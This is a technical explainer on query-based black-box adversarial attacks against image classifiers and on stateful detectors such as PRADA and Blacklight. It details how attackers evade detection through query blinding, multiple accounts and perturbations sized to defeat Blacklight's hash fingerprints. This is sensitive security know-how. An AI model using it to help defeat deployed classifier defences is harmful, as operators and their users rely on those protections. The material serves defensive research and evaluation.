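# Detecting query-based black-box attacks: Blacklight and other defences that compare requests

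## How query-based attacks work and why their requests resemble each other

In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker learns how to fool a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and studying its outputs, without needing a copy of the model or knowledge of its internal workings. The usual target is a commercial image classifier that returns a label for each picture a customer uploads. One attack commonly takes thousands of requests, which gives the model's operator something to look for. A stateful detector stores past requests and compares each new one with them, on the expectation that an attacker's requests look far more alike than those of ordinary users. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first detector of this kind. The best known is the system described in *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022).

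### What the attacker wants and what the model reveals

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner require the distance between a natural input x and its altered version x′ to be less than a bound ε, and the classifier f to give them different labels, f(x) ≠ f(x′). The bound ε is called the perturbation budget. Researchers mostly measure the distance as either L∞, the largest change to any single colour value in the image, or L2, the straight-line distance across all the values. On a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.05 lets the attacker shift each value by about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label the attacker chose, which is considerably harder.

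An attacker with full access to a model can compute its gradient, which shows how fast the model's output changes as each colour value in the image rises. Following the gradient leads quickly to a misclassified image. A black-box attacker has to infer the same information from the model's answers. Score-based attacks use the model's class probabilities, while decision-based attacks use only the final label, which reveals less. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) gave commercial examples of both kinds of answer. Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for its top classes, and photo-tagging apps attached labels without scores. In their experiments on a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their targeted attack needed a median of 11,550 requests when it could use the class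 probabilities and about 2.7 million when it had only labels.

### One round of the NES attack

Most query-based attacks combine a few operations. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) highlights three: estimating a gradient from points around the current image, taking a step of suitable size, and locating the decision boundary, which is the surface in the space of all images where the model's label changes.

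The score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues needs only the gradient estimate and the step. It goes by the name NES, after natural evolution strategies, the optimisation method behind it. The obvious way to estimate a gradient would be to nudge each colour value up and down in turn and record the change in probability. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, that costs 536,406 requests for a single gradient. NES nudges all the values at once, in random directions. The attacker draws n directions u₁, …, uₙ from a normal distribution, sends one image on either side of the current image x for each direction, and combines the answers:

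g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

P is the model's probability for the class the attacker wants, and σ sets how far the probes lie from x. Each direction's weight in the sum is the change in probability along it, so a direction that lowers the probability has a negative weight.

A toy case with invented figures shows the arithmetic. Suppose an "image" has just two colour values, x = (0.500, 0.500), and the model gives the wanted class a probability of 0.200. The attacker picks σ = 0.001 and draws the directions u₁ = (1, 0.5) and u₂ = (−0.5, 1). That makes four requests:

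| Request | Image sent | Probability of the wanted class |
|---|---|---|
| x + σu₁ | (0.5010, 0.5005) | 0.2020 |
| x − σu₁ | (0.4990, 0.4995) | 0.1980 |
| x + σu₂ | (0.4995, 0.5010) | 0.1965 |
| x − σu₂ | (0.5005, 0.4990) | 0.2035 |

The differences are 0.004 along u₁ and −0.007 along u₂. Multiplying each direction by its difference and adding the results gives (0.0075, −0.0050), and dividing by 2nσ = 0.004 gives g = (1.875, −1.25), so the first colour value should go up and the second down. NES keeps only the signs of g and moves every value by a fixed step, such as 0.01, which takes the image to (0.510, 0.490). If a value now differs from the original picture by more than ε, the attacker clips it to the limit. The next round starts from the new image.

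In the ImageNet experiments, σ was 0.001, the step was 0.01 and the budget was 0.05, with 50 probes in each round. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 test images. The median attack took 11,550 requests, or 231 rounds.

### Searching with labels alone

A decision-based attacker learns nothing from small changes to most inputs, because none of them changes the label. Small changes are informative only near the decision boundary, where they can change the label, so these attacks work along that boundary.

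*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary attack, which starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and works towards the original picture. The starting image can be random noise for an untargeted attack, or any picture of the target class for a targeted one. Each step begins with a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original unchanged. If the model still misclassifies the image, the attacker makes a small move towards the original and keeps the result only if the model misclassifies that too. Both moves are fractions of the remaining distance, and the attack adjusts these fractions as it goes. About half of the sideways moves should produce images that are still misclassified, a sign that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. If far fewer do, the attacker shortens the sideways move. The search has converged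 when the move towards the original shrinks to almost nothing.

A rejected move in the Boundary attack is a wasted request. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put the rejections to use. A round of HopSkipJump opens with a binary search on the line between a misclassified image and the original, halving the interval until the attacker holds a point almost on the boundary. Around that point the attacker sends a batch of B random probes and averages their directions:

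g = (1 / B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Here φ is +1 if the probe is still misclassified and −1 if it is not, so the attack uses a label where NES uses a probability. In practice the attack first subtracts the average φ, which steadies the estimate when most probes fall on one side. The attacker then steps in the direction g. In round t, the attacker first tries a step length equal to the distance to the original divided by √t, then halves it until the resulting image is still misclassified. The next round starts with another binary search. The first batch has 100 probes and later ones grow with √t, so the fourth round uses 200.

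HopSkipJump needed substantially fewer requests than the Boundary attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, untargeted HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 requests and 0.21 after 5,000. The Boundary attack's median was 2.78 after 1,000 requests and 2.34 after 5,000, and it took 20,000 requests to reach 0.27.

Attacks developed since then need fewer requests, but they still need many. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran targeted label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.03. HopSkipJump succeeded in 3.5% of attempts within 500 requests and 51.8% within 5,000, while their own attack reached 14.4% and 81.0%. On ImageNet, with a much looser budget of 0.2 and one example image of the target class, their attack reached 17.1% and 40.2%.

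### Where the near-duplicates come from

A gradient estimate describes the slope at one point, so the probes must be close together, where the slope is roughly constant, for the estimate to be accurate. With σ at 0.001, an NES probe typically shifts a colour value by a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. HopSkipJump sets its probe distance to the remaining distance to the original image divided by the number of colour values. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 1/150,528 of the remaining distance.

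Steps are larger than probes but still small. An NES step of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness levels, and clipping keeps every working image within ε of the original, so any two differ by at most 2ε in any colour value. A binary search sends images that all lie on one line, and each gap is half the size of the previous one, so after ten halvings the gap is less than a thousandth of the first.

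Li and colleagues ran eight attacks, including NES, Boundary and HopSkipJump, against an ImageNet classifier and measured the average L2 distance between consecutive requests. It was 20 to 380 times smaller than the average distance between benign images, which they estimated from 2,000 random pairs. That gap leaves plenty of room to set a threshold, but random pairs are an easy comparison because unrelated photographs have little in common. Users also upload neighbouring frames of a video or several shots of one scene, and the measurement does not show how often a defence would wrongly flag these requests.

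The 2020 preprint of *Blacklight* gives a further, less secure argument for the similarity. It calls the similarity an invariant of query-based attacks, because the finished example has to lie within the perturbation budget and the search must therefore converge on images close to the original. But the budget limits only the finished example, and the threat model in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) explicitly leaves the intermediate requests unrestricted. An attacker may send images far from the original and return to it only at the end. GuidedRay already does something like this in its opening phase, although for efficiency rather than evasion. It rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to pictures of the target class, derives a search direction from each result, and uses one request to test it. It starts the usual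 binary searches only when a direction works.

The similarity is best understood as a by-product of efficient local search. An attacker can reduce it by spacing requests farther apart, but this makes the gradient estimates less accurate. Much of the later contest between attackers and defenders is over how much accuracy the attacker loses.

### The detector as a pipeline

Stateful detectors share a basic structure, which Feng and colleagues describe as a pipeline. When a request arrives, a feature extractor turns it into a compact representation, either a vector of numbers or, as in Blacklight, a small set of hash values. The detector compares this representation with those of past requests, kept in a query store, and computes a similarity score, such as the distance to the nearest stored request or the average distance to several of the nearest. It also adds the new representation to the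 store. If the score passes a threshold, the request counts as a collision and the operator takes action, usually by rejecting the request or banning the account. Otherwise the request goes to the classifier and the user receives the answer.

An attacker can try to exploit a choice in every part of the pipeline. An operator who keeps a separate store for each account never compares requests from different accounts, so an attacker can split one attack among many accounts (Sybil accounts). A single store for all users prevents this, but the operator must then check each request against everyone's history. Storage is finite in either case. Li and colleagues assume that the operator clears the store every day or two, and a patient attacker can wait for that. The threshold has the most direct effect, because a looser one catches attacks whose requests lie further apart but also flags more ordinary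 users. The attacker can even learn from a refusal that the last request was too close to an earlier one.

### How researchers score a detector

Five measures recur in the experiments. The definitions below largely follow those of Li and colleagues.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attack detection rate | Share of attacks in which the detector flags at least one request before the attack is complete |
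| Detection coverage | Share of all requests in an attack that the detector flags |
| Requests before detection | Number of attack requests the model answers before the first flag |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that yield an adversarial example within the budget of requests and perturbation |
| False positive rate | Share of ordinary requests that the detector wrongly flags |

Detecting an attack is easy to confuse with coverage, the share of the attack's requests that are flagged. Suppose an attack makes 1,000 requests and the detector flags only the third. The attack counts as detected after just two answered requests, but coverage is 0.1%. If the operator only rejects flagged requests, the attacker loses one answer and continues. Early detection is useful when it leads to a ban and new accounts are expensive. A detector that rejects requests one at a time needs very high coverage,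 and the attack success rate under rejection shows whether the defence works.

Success rates also depend on how many requests the attacker may make. Li and colleagues let each attack run for up to 100,000 requests, whereas Ali and colleagues give 10,000 as the usual limit, so a 0% success rate in one experiment may not be comparable with 0% in another. What Ali and colleagues call the "average hit rate" corresponds to detection coverage. Even a low false positive rate can affect many people. Facebook's content moderation handles about 300 million images a day, according to figures that Li and colleagues cite, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 300,000 wrongly flagged images daily.

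### Attacks that give the detector nothing to compare

All of this assumes that the attacker searches for an adversarial example by querying the target model. In a substitute-model attack, the attacker instead obtains or trains another model for the same task, computes an adversarial example on it with full access to its gradient, and submits the finished image to the target. The attack relies on the tendency of such images to fool more than one model. The thousands of near-duplicates stay on the attacker's computer, and the target receives only one image. The defence's store of past requests holds nothing similar unless the attacker has already sent the original, which the attack does not require. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledged from the start that their approach by definition cannot detect such attacks. Some versions do query the target beforehand to label training data for the substitute,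 but those requests need not be variations on the image that the attacker later alters.

The gap is more serious when the examples transfer well. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) built untargeted examples from 2,000 ImageNet pictures without querying the target models, using an L∞ budget of 16 brightness steps out of 255. When the substitute and target models were both conventionally trained, the targets classified only 32.9% of the altered pictures correctly. Targeted examples have transferred much less reliably. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 attack on the commercial classifier Clarifai in which 18% transferred. An attacker who needs one specific wrong label therefore has more reason to query the target, which exposes a sequence of requests.

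Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed covering the gap with a second defence, ensemble adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples built on several other models. Li and colleagues suggest the same combination for Blacklight. Awad and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, though they used a simpler form of adversarial training. Their adversarially trained targets held up better against conventional substitutes, with 48.1% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 13.2% when the attacker's substitute was also adversarially trained. A stateful detector might still help a little, because an attacker whose first example fails may submit several variants of the same picture. Ali and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested detectors systematically in that situation.

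## Watching each account with a learned measure of similarity

Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed their 2019 detector for a service that requires customers to open an account and gives them only a label for each image. The detector keeps a separate record of each account's requests, and the operator cancels an account when a new request is too similar to many of its earlier ones. An attacker can then open another account and continue, so they judged the defence by how many accounts an attacker would use up to produce one adversarial example.

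### Teaching a network which images look alike

Chen and colleagues decided against the simplest way to compare two images, which is to take the L2 distance between their colour values. A slight shift or rotation leaves a picture looking the same but changes most of its colour values, so an attacker could easily make near-duplicates appear unrelated. The operator would also have to store every customer's images in full, which costs more and creates a privacy risk.

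Their alternative was an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a vector of 256 numbers and places similar-looking images close together. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so its vector is a twelfth as long. To build the encoder, they trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier, replaced its last layer with one that outputs the 256 numbers, and continued training on pairs of images. A matching pair was a training image and an altered copy of it, for example shifted, rotated, cropped or brightened. A non-matching pair was two different training images. The training minimised a contrastive loss, which takes one pair of each kind:

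L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

The vectors eᵢ and eₚ belong to the matching pair, and eⱼ and eₙ to the non-matching pair. The first term pulls matching images together, and the second pushes non-matching images apart until the distance between them reaches the margin m, which was √10. If the matching vectors are 1 apart and the non-matching vectors are 2 apart, the loss is 1 + (10 − 4) = 7. If training then moves the non-matching vectors to a distance of 4, the second term drops to zero, because 16 exceeds 10, and the loss falls to 1.

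### Fifty neighbours and a threshold

When a request arrives, the detector encodes it, finds the 50 nearest vectors in the account's record and averages the 50 distances. It flags the request if the average is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if the whole set arrived as requests in random order. Feng and colleagues later tested the detector with a threshold of 1.44. Like Blacklight's random pairs, the training images are mostly unrelated, so the 0.1% figure doesn't account for customers who upload similar pictures.

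Averaging over a larger number of neighbours, k, lets the operator raise the threshold without flagging more ordinary requests, because an ordinary photograph may have one or two close lookalikes in the record but rarely has 50. A higher threshold forces an attacker to spread requests further apart. But the detector cannot flag anything until the record holds k requests, so a larger k also gives each account more answers before detection can start. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, the threshold rose steeply until about k = 50 and then levelled off, so they chose 50.

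After a detection, the operator clears the record and bans the account, either immediately or after a random number of further requests. An attacker who sees many immediate bans could slowly learn how the operator's secret encoder compares images, and delaying the ban makes this harder. In one version, the operator bans accounts only at preset request counts, each 10% higher than the last, so the attacker gets at most 10% more answers per account.

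### One detection for every 51 requests

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 against two targeted attacks, Boundary and the label-only version of NES, with an L∞ budget of 0.05. They let each attack continue after a detection, as if from a new account, and both succeeded every time. Boundary needed an average of 14,720 requests and triggered 288 detections, while NES needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377.

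Dividing requests by detections gives 51 in both cases. The detector needs 50 stored requests before it can compute its average, so the 51st request is the earliest it can flag. After each detection, the operator clears the record and the count starts again. The attacks' requests were so alike that the detector flagged them at almost every opportunity. For an attack that makes no effort to hide, the number of detections is therefore its number of requests divided by 51.

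The model answers 50 of every 51 requests, so detection coverage stays at about 2% however similar the requests are. An attacker who knows k can avoid detection entirely by moving to a new account after 50 requests, before the detector has enough requests to compare. The average Boundary attack would then use 295 accounts instead of 288.

### Query blinding

To get more answers from each account, an attacker has to make the requests look less alike. Chen and colleagues devised a general method for this and named it query blinding, after blind signatures in cryptography. To learn the model's answer for an image x without submitting x, the attacker applies a random blinding function, which produces one or more altered images that lie far from x. A revealing function then estimates the answer for x from the answers for the altered images. In the simplest version, the attacker brightens or rotates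 x by a random amount, submits the result and assumes that x would get the same label.

The label-only NES attack sees no probabilities, so it estimates them by submitting 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and counting how many receive each label. Chen and colleagues disguised the queries at this step by replacing the noise with one of eight kinds of random alteration, and they cut the number of copies to two. They also trained an auto-encoder, a network that reconstructs its input, to disguise images by adding random variation that preserved the label but put a large L2 distance between any two versions of the same image. For comparison, they ran a simpler detector that measured L2 distance between the images themselves.

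| Attack and disguise | Success rate | Requests | Detections with the encoder | Detections with L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, mild brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 263 |
| NES, strong brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
| NES, strong contrast changes | 37% | 19,100 | 375 | 85 |
| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 12 |
| Boundary, brightness changes | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | not given |
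| Boundary, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | not given |

The requests and detections are averages over successful attempts, so they leave out what an attacker spends on failures.

With mild brightness changes, NES triggered 264 detections instead of 6,377, but only because the attack was shorter. It still triggered one detection for every 51 requests, so the changes hid nothing. The attack made fewer requests because it sent two copies of each image instead of 50, which also made it less reliable. When the alteration was a random rescaling of the colour values, NES succeeded in 83% of attempts with 50 copies and a limit of 5 million requests, but in only 27% with two copies and a limit of 200,000.

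The encoder helped with stronger alterations. Under strong brightness changes, it led to one detection every 51 requests, compared with one every 408 for the simpler detector. Of these disguises, only the auto-encoder clearly worked against the encoder, raising the interval to about 140 requests for both attacks. Brightness changes disrupted Boundary's step-size adjustment, so its steps shrank too soon and the attack stalled.

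Chen and colleagues also tried combining requests with a substitute model. The attacker submitted widely differing variants of one picture, trained a small model on the answers, and built the adversarial example on that model. The attack triggered only 82 detections in 8,192 requests, but it succeeded in just 14% of attempts, even though any wrong label counted as success.

The encoder had an advantage in these tests because it had been trained on the same eight kinds of alteration that the attacks used. It had not been trained on the auto-encoder's redrawn images, which were the hardest to detect. The auto-encoder was trained only to increase L2 distance, not to fool an encoder. Chen and colleagues suggest training an auto-encoder against a stand-in for the secret encoder, which might well bring the count below 97.

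The defence has a more basic problem when the model returns probabilities. The attacker can pick a random direction and submit two images along it, at distances d and d + h from x, where h is small. If the model returns probabilities y₀ and y₁, and behaves roughly like a straight line over that distance, the probability at x is about

y₀ + (d / h) · (y₀ − y₁)

If d is five times h, for example, answers of 0.30 and 0.31 imply a probability of 0.25 at x. The two images are close to each other, but one close neighbour barely lowers the average distance to 50 neighbours. Chen and colleagues found that this extrapolation let the score-based NES attack succeed against their detector, so their favourable results apply only to services that return just labels.

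### PRADA's test of the distances

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a different way to watch accounts. The method was meant to catch customers copying a model, but *Blacklight* later tested it against searches for adversarial examples. PRADA checks whether the distances between an account's requests follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow this distribution, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between ordinary customers' requests to do the same. An attacker who generates images at carefully chosen distances produces spikes at particular values instead.

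For each new image, PRADA takes the class that the model assigns and measures the L2 distance to the nearest earlier image of that class from the same account. To save memory, it compares the image with only some of the earlier ones, leaving out those that were themselves unusually close to a predecessor. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how well a set of numbers fits a normal distribution:

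W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

The dᵢ are the distances, d̄ is their mean, and d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance. The constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the distances fit a normal distribution poorly. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold. In tests with simulated customers, a threshold of 0.96 produced no false alarms for a model that reads handwritten digits, but a traffic-sign model needed a threshold of 0.87. The operator therefore has to set the threshold from real customers' requests.

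An attacker can restore the bell shape by adding dummy requests at the missing distances. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take roughly three to ten dummy requests for each useful one in the copying attacks they studied. Their estimate is a lower bound, because they chose suitable distances without producing images to match them. Simple methods, such as adding random noise to ordinary pictures, did not evade the test. However, Chen and colleagues point out that PRADA's reliance on L2 distance leaves it open to query blinding.

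### What another account costs

An attacker with enough accounts doesn't need dummy requests or disguises. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged this about PRADA, and Li and colleagues tested it in *Blacklight* by running eight attacks on CIFAR-10, moving to a new account after each ban. Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector first flagged a request after an average of 52 to 54 requests, depending on the attack, and PRADA after 111 to 115. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged 1.0% to 2.1% of all requests, roughly the one in 51 that its design permits, and PRADA flagged 0.8% to 0.9%. Neither defence changed any attack's success rate, which ranged from 85% to 100%. In one example, Chen and colleagues' detector stopped six of an attack's 328 requests.

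Feng and colleagues counted the accounts an attacker needs. The attacker first checks whether the service keeps separate records for each account, by submitting one image repeatedly until the operator bans the account and then submitting it again from a second account. If the second account gets an answer, the records are separate. This test takes about 50 requests and one extra account. Including the test, six attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded in at least 98% of attempts and needed an average of 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack. Square, a score-based attack that alters random square patches, needed two. SurFree, a label-only attack that searches random directions without estimating a gradient, needed three. Boundary needed 14 and HopSkipJump needed 21.

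The detector had not become any worse since 2019, when Boundary used up 288 accounts. Dividing Feng and colleagues' request counts by 51 and rounding up gives almost exactly their numbers of accounts. HopSkipJump's 1,063 requests, for instance, come to 21. The attacks needed fewer requests, partly because the tasks were easier. Boundary now needed only to produce some wrong label, NES had access to probabilities, and the label-only attacks had a looser limit, on the average change across the image rather than the largest. But HopSkipJump had to reach a specific label using labels alone, as the 2019 attacks did, so more efficient attacks probably explain much of the difference too.

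Chen and colleagues had anticipated the objection about multiple accounts. They accepted that attackers may open as many as they like, but assumed that each one requires something such as a fee or a valid credit card or phone number. They aimed to make attacks more expensive, and estimated how much more an attacker would pay to avoid detection on a single account. They supposed that the detector remembers the last 10,000 requests and that the attacker somehow knows when the next request would trigger a detection. Each time, the attacker submits 10,000 unrelated images to push the old ones out of the record. An attacker using their best attack, NES with the auto-encoder, would have to do this 97 times. At Google Cloud Vision's price of $1.50 per 1,000 requests, the total is about $1,500, compared with $20 for an attack on an undefended model. The operator would pay less than a tenth of a cent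 per month to store each customer's record.

An attacker would spend the $1,500 only if they kept using one account. Flushing the record costs $15 each time, so anyone who can open a new account for less would do that instead. Chen and colleagues also considered a detector that remembers requests for 100 hours. Waiting for its record to clear 97 times would take just over 13 months with one account, but about 40 days with ten accounts used in parallel.

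The disagreement is therefore partly about the price of an account, for which neither side gives a figure. Li and colleagues assume that attackers can obtain accounts easily and cite studies showing that they often do. Strict identity checks could make that assumption wrong for some services. Feng and colleagues reply that expensive accounts would help little now that attacks can finish with two or three. Even at $15 each, SurFree's three accounts would cost $45. The operator also can't just lower k to ban accounts sooner, because Chen and colleagues' own analysis implies that false positives would rise steeply unless the threshold fell as well. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) extends the objection to account-level defences in general. One of these, Boundary Detection, flags accounts that send many images close to the decision boundary,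 without comparing the images to each other. It too loses track of an attacker who spreads those images across accounts.

Li and colleagues tested the obvious fix, a single record shared by all customers, with a million stored CIFAR-10 requests. The 2019 detector took 12 seconds to check each new request and PRADA took 3.4 seconds, while the model needed 50 milliseconds to classify the image. PRADA also became much less accurate, because one attacker's requests hardly affect the distribution of distances across all customers. Both detection times grow in proportion to the number of stored requests, so a shared record is practical only with a much faster way of finding near-duplicates.

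## Blacklight's fingerprints, step by step

Blacklight keeps one query store for all customers, so it needs a fast way to search millions of earlier requests. Comparing the images directly is too slow. In *Blacklight*, Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet photograph with a million stored ones, using five threads on a six-core server.

Looking up hashes is much faster. A hash function turns a piece of data into a fixed-length number, which a computer can find in a table without searching the other entries. Perceptual hashes already do this for pictures, for instance to find copies of copyrighted photographs. But they are designed to match a picture even after heavy editing, so they also tend to match different frames of a video or several shots of one object. Li and colleagues wanted a hash that would match an attacker's requests, which usually differ by much less, but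 not ordinary images that look similar.

### An idea from plagiarism detection

Changing one letter in a document completely changes its cryptographic hash (SHA-3, for example), so the hash can identify exact copies but not near-copies. Document fingerprinting avoids this by hashing many short, overlapping passages separately and keeping a small sample of the hashes. Editing a sentence changes only the hashes of the passages that include the edited text, and the two versions still share most of the others. Li and colleagues cite systems from the 1990s that used this method to find copied documents and similar files, and later systems that used it to detect spam and malware.

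Blacklight rounds an image's colour values coarsely before hashing them, because an attacker may change every value slightly and leave no passage intact. Documents don't need this step, since most passages stay identical when someone edits the text.

### Rounding with a secret offset

The rounding formula, for a colour value x between 0 and 255, is

Q(x) = ⌊((x + s) mod 255) / q⌋

Here s is the value at the same position in the salt image, an image of random values that the operator generates and keeps secret. The "mod 255" wraps sums of 255 or more back to the start of the scale, and the outer brackets mean rounding down. The quantisation step, q, is 50 by default. This gives six levels, from 0 to 5, although level 5 covers only values from 250 to 254 after wrapping.

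For example, a colour value of 120 plus a salt of 87 gives 207, which is level 4. With this salt, every value from 113 to 162 is at level 4. If the salt is random, changing a value by one brightness step moves it to another level only when the sum is right beside one of six boundaries. The chance of that is 6 in 255, or 2.4%.

Blacklight uses the rounded copy only for comparison. If it doesn't flag the request, the classifier receives the original image, so the operator can add the detector without changing the model or reducing its accuracy.

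### From image to fingerprint

Blacklight next lays the rows of the rounded image end to end. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it becomes a sequence of 3,072 levels. Blacklight slides a window of w levels along this sequence, moving it p places at a time. The number of windows is

N = (|x| − w + p) / p

where |x| is the length of the sequence. With the default settings for CIFAR-10, w = 20 and p = 1, this gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 windows. Each window covers just under seven pixels, and most levels belong to 20 different windows.

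Blacklight then combines each window with another secret random value, the hash salt, and applies SHA-3. This produces 3,053 numbers that look random. The fingerprint is the S largest of these numbers, where S is 50 by default.

A toy example with invented figures shows the whole process. Suppose an image has only six colour values, and an attacker sends a slightly altered copy of it:

| Salt | First image | Level | Second image | Level |
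|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 120 | 4 | 121 | 4 |
| 30 | 122 | 3 | 119 | 2 |
| 201 | 125 | 1 | 126 | 1 |
| 14 | 60 | 1 | 59 | 1 |
| 240 | 58 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| 95 | 61 | 3 | 60 | 3 |

All six colour values differ, but only one has moved to another level. With a window of three levels and a sliding step of one, each image has four windows:

| First image | Hash | Second image | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
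| 4 3 1 | 5127 | 4 2 1 | 2948 |
| 3 1 1 | 9034 | 2 1 1 | 6403 |
| 1 1 0 | 7710 | 1 1 0 | 7710 |
| 1 0 3 | 8266 | 1 0 3 | 8266 |

If a fingerprint holds the two largest hashes, the first image's fingerprint is 9034 and 8266 and the second's is 8266 and 7710, so they share one of their two hashes. The changed level altered two windows, which removed 9034 from the second fingerprint, and 7710 took its place.

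### Why the largest hashes make a good sample

Keeping all 3,053 hashes would make the store about 60 times as large, so Blacklight needs a sample. It can't pick 50 windows at random each time, because two independent samples would share less than one window on average (50 × 50 / 3,053 ≈ 0.8), and Blacklight would miss even an exact copy of an image.

Choosing the largest hashes solves this, because a given window always produces the same hash. The same image therefore always has the same fingerprint, and a hash that is among the largest in one image will probably be among the largest in a near-copy too. *Blacklight*'s lead author, Li, checked this on 10,000 pairs of attack requests in a doctoral dissertation, *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild* (2023). The closer two rounded images were, the more hashes their fingerprints shared.

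An attacker cannot predict the sample, however, because the size of a hash doesn't depend on what the window looks like, and calculating it requires both salts. Choosing the largest hashes also selects windows in different places in each image. If the operator instead used the windows at 50 secret positions for every image, the sample would also be repeatable, but an attacker who worked out the positions could avoid detection on any image by changing the values there.

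### One table for all customers

The query store is a table in which each hash points to the past requests whose fingerprints contain it. When a request arrives, Blacklight looks up its 50 hashes, collects the past requests listed under them, and counts how often each one appears. If an earlier request appears 41 times, the two fingerprints share 41 hashes. Blacklight flags the new request if any count is above the threshold T, which is 25 by default, so flagging requires at least 26 shared hashes.

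Blacklight needs only one close match, not 50 neighbours like the 2019 detector, so an attacker's second request can already trigger a flag.

Li and colleagues considered three responses to a flagged request. Banning the account would punish innocent customers severely for a false alarm. Sending misleading answers could help identify the attacker, but the operator would have to work out plausible wrong answers, keep track of them, and avoid accidentally giving a correct one. They chose to reject the request and do nothing else. An innocent customer then loses only one answer, but Blacklight must detect a high proportion of the attack requests.

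### How many hashes survive a change

Suppose that two images differ in D of their N windows. They share the other N − D, so if the 50 hashes in a fingerprint are a random sample, the expected number of matches is roughly

50 × (N − D) / N

For CIFAR-10, 1,000 changed windows leave 50 × 2,053 / 3,053 ≈ 34 matches, and 2,000 changed windows leave about 17. The formula slightly overestimates the overlap. Because the changed windows have different hashes, a shared window's hash may be among the 50 largest in one image but fall just outside them in the other. Allowing for this lowers the averages to about 32 and 16.

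The actual number of matches varies around the average, so Li derived an upper bound on the probability of a flag:

P(flag) ≤ Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed from k = T + 1 to the smaller of S and N − D

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items from a fixed collection without putting them back. Here the items are the 3,053 windows, of which N − D are shared and D are changed. The bound is the probability that a draw of 50 windows contains more than 25 shared ones.

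The proof starts from the fact that matches can come only from shared windows. It then imagines a better sampling method than Blacklight's, one that always picks the same shared windows for both images, for example by their position. Every shared window in one sample is then in the other too, so the number of matches equals the number of white balls. Blacklight's method can only do worse, because it sometimes picks a shared window for one image and not for the other. For CIFAR-10, the bound gives these values:

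| Changed windows, D | Approximate expected matches | Upper bound on the probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | about 99% |
| 1,500 | 25 | about 49% |
| 2,000 | 17 | under 1% |
| 2,638 | 7 | under 1 in 10 billion |

The probability falls steeply around 1,500 changed windows. If the operator raised T to 40, the midpoint of the drop would be about 585, and Blacklight would flag only much closer copies.

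The last row shows the closest pair of ordinary CIFAR-10 images that Li found, which differed in 2,638 windows. The bound applies to a single pair, but Blacklight compares each request with the whole store. Even if the store held a million images that close to the new one, the chance of a false flag would be below 0.01%. The margin is therefore wide for mostly unrelated pictures, though not necessarily for near-duplicates.

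An upper bound can limit false alarms, but guaranteeing that Blacklight will catch an attack would require a lower bound. For attacks, Li relies on measurements from CIFAR-10, where the actual share of flagged pairs was close to the upper bound. The result still depends on D, which an attacker can try to increase.

### What counts as a small change

The number of changed windows depends as much on where an attacker changes an image as on how large the changes are. The rounding formula gives an estimate of the effect of moving every colour value by the same amount, up or down. The estimates below assume a random salt image and CIFAR-10 settings.

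| Change to every colour value | Values that move to another level | Windows that stay the same | Expected matches out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ brightness step | 0.6% | 89% | 44 |
| 1 step | 2.4% | 62% | 31 |
| 2½ steps | 5.9% | 30% | 15 |
| 5 steps | 11.8% | 8% | 4 |
| 13 steps | 27% | under 1% | 0 |

A window stays the same only if all 20 of its levels do, so the number of matches drops quickly. On these estimates, changing every value by about one and a half steps out of 255, which nobody would notice by eye, is enough to bring the average down to the threshold.

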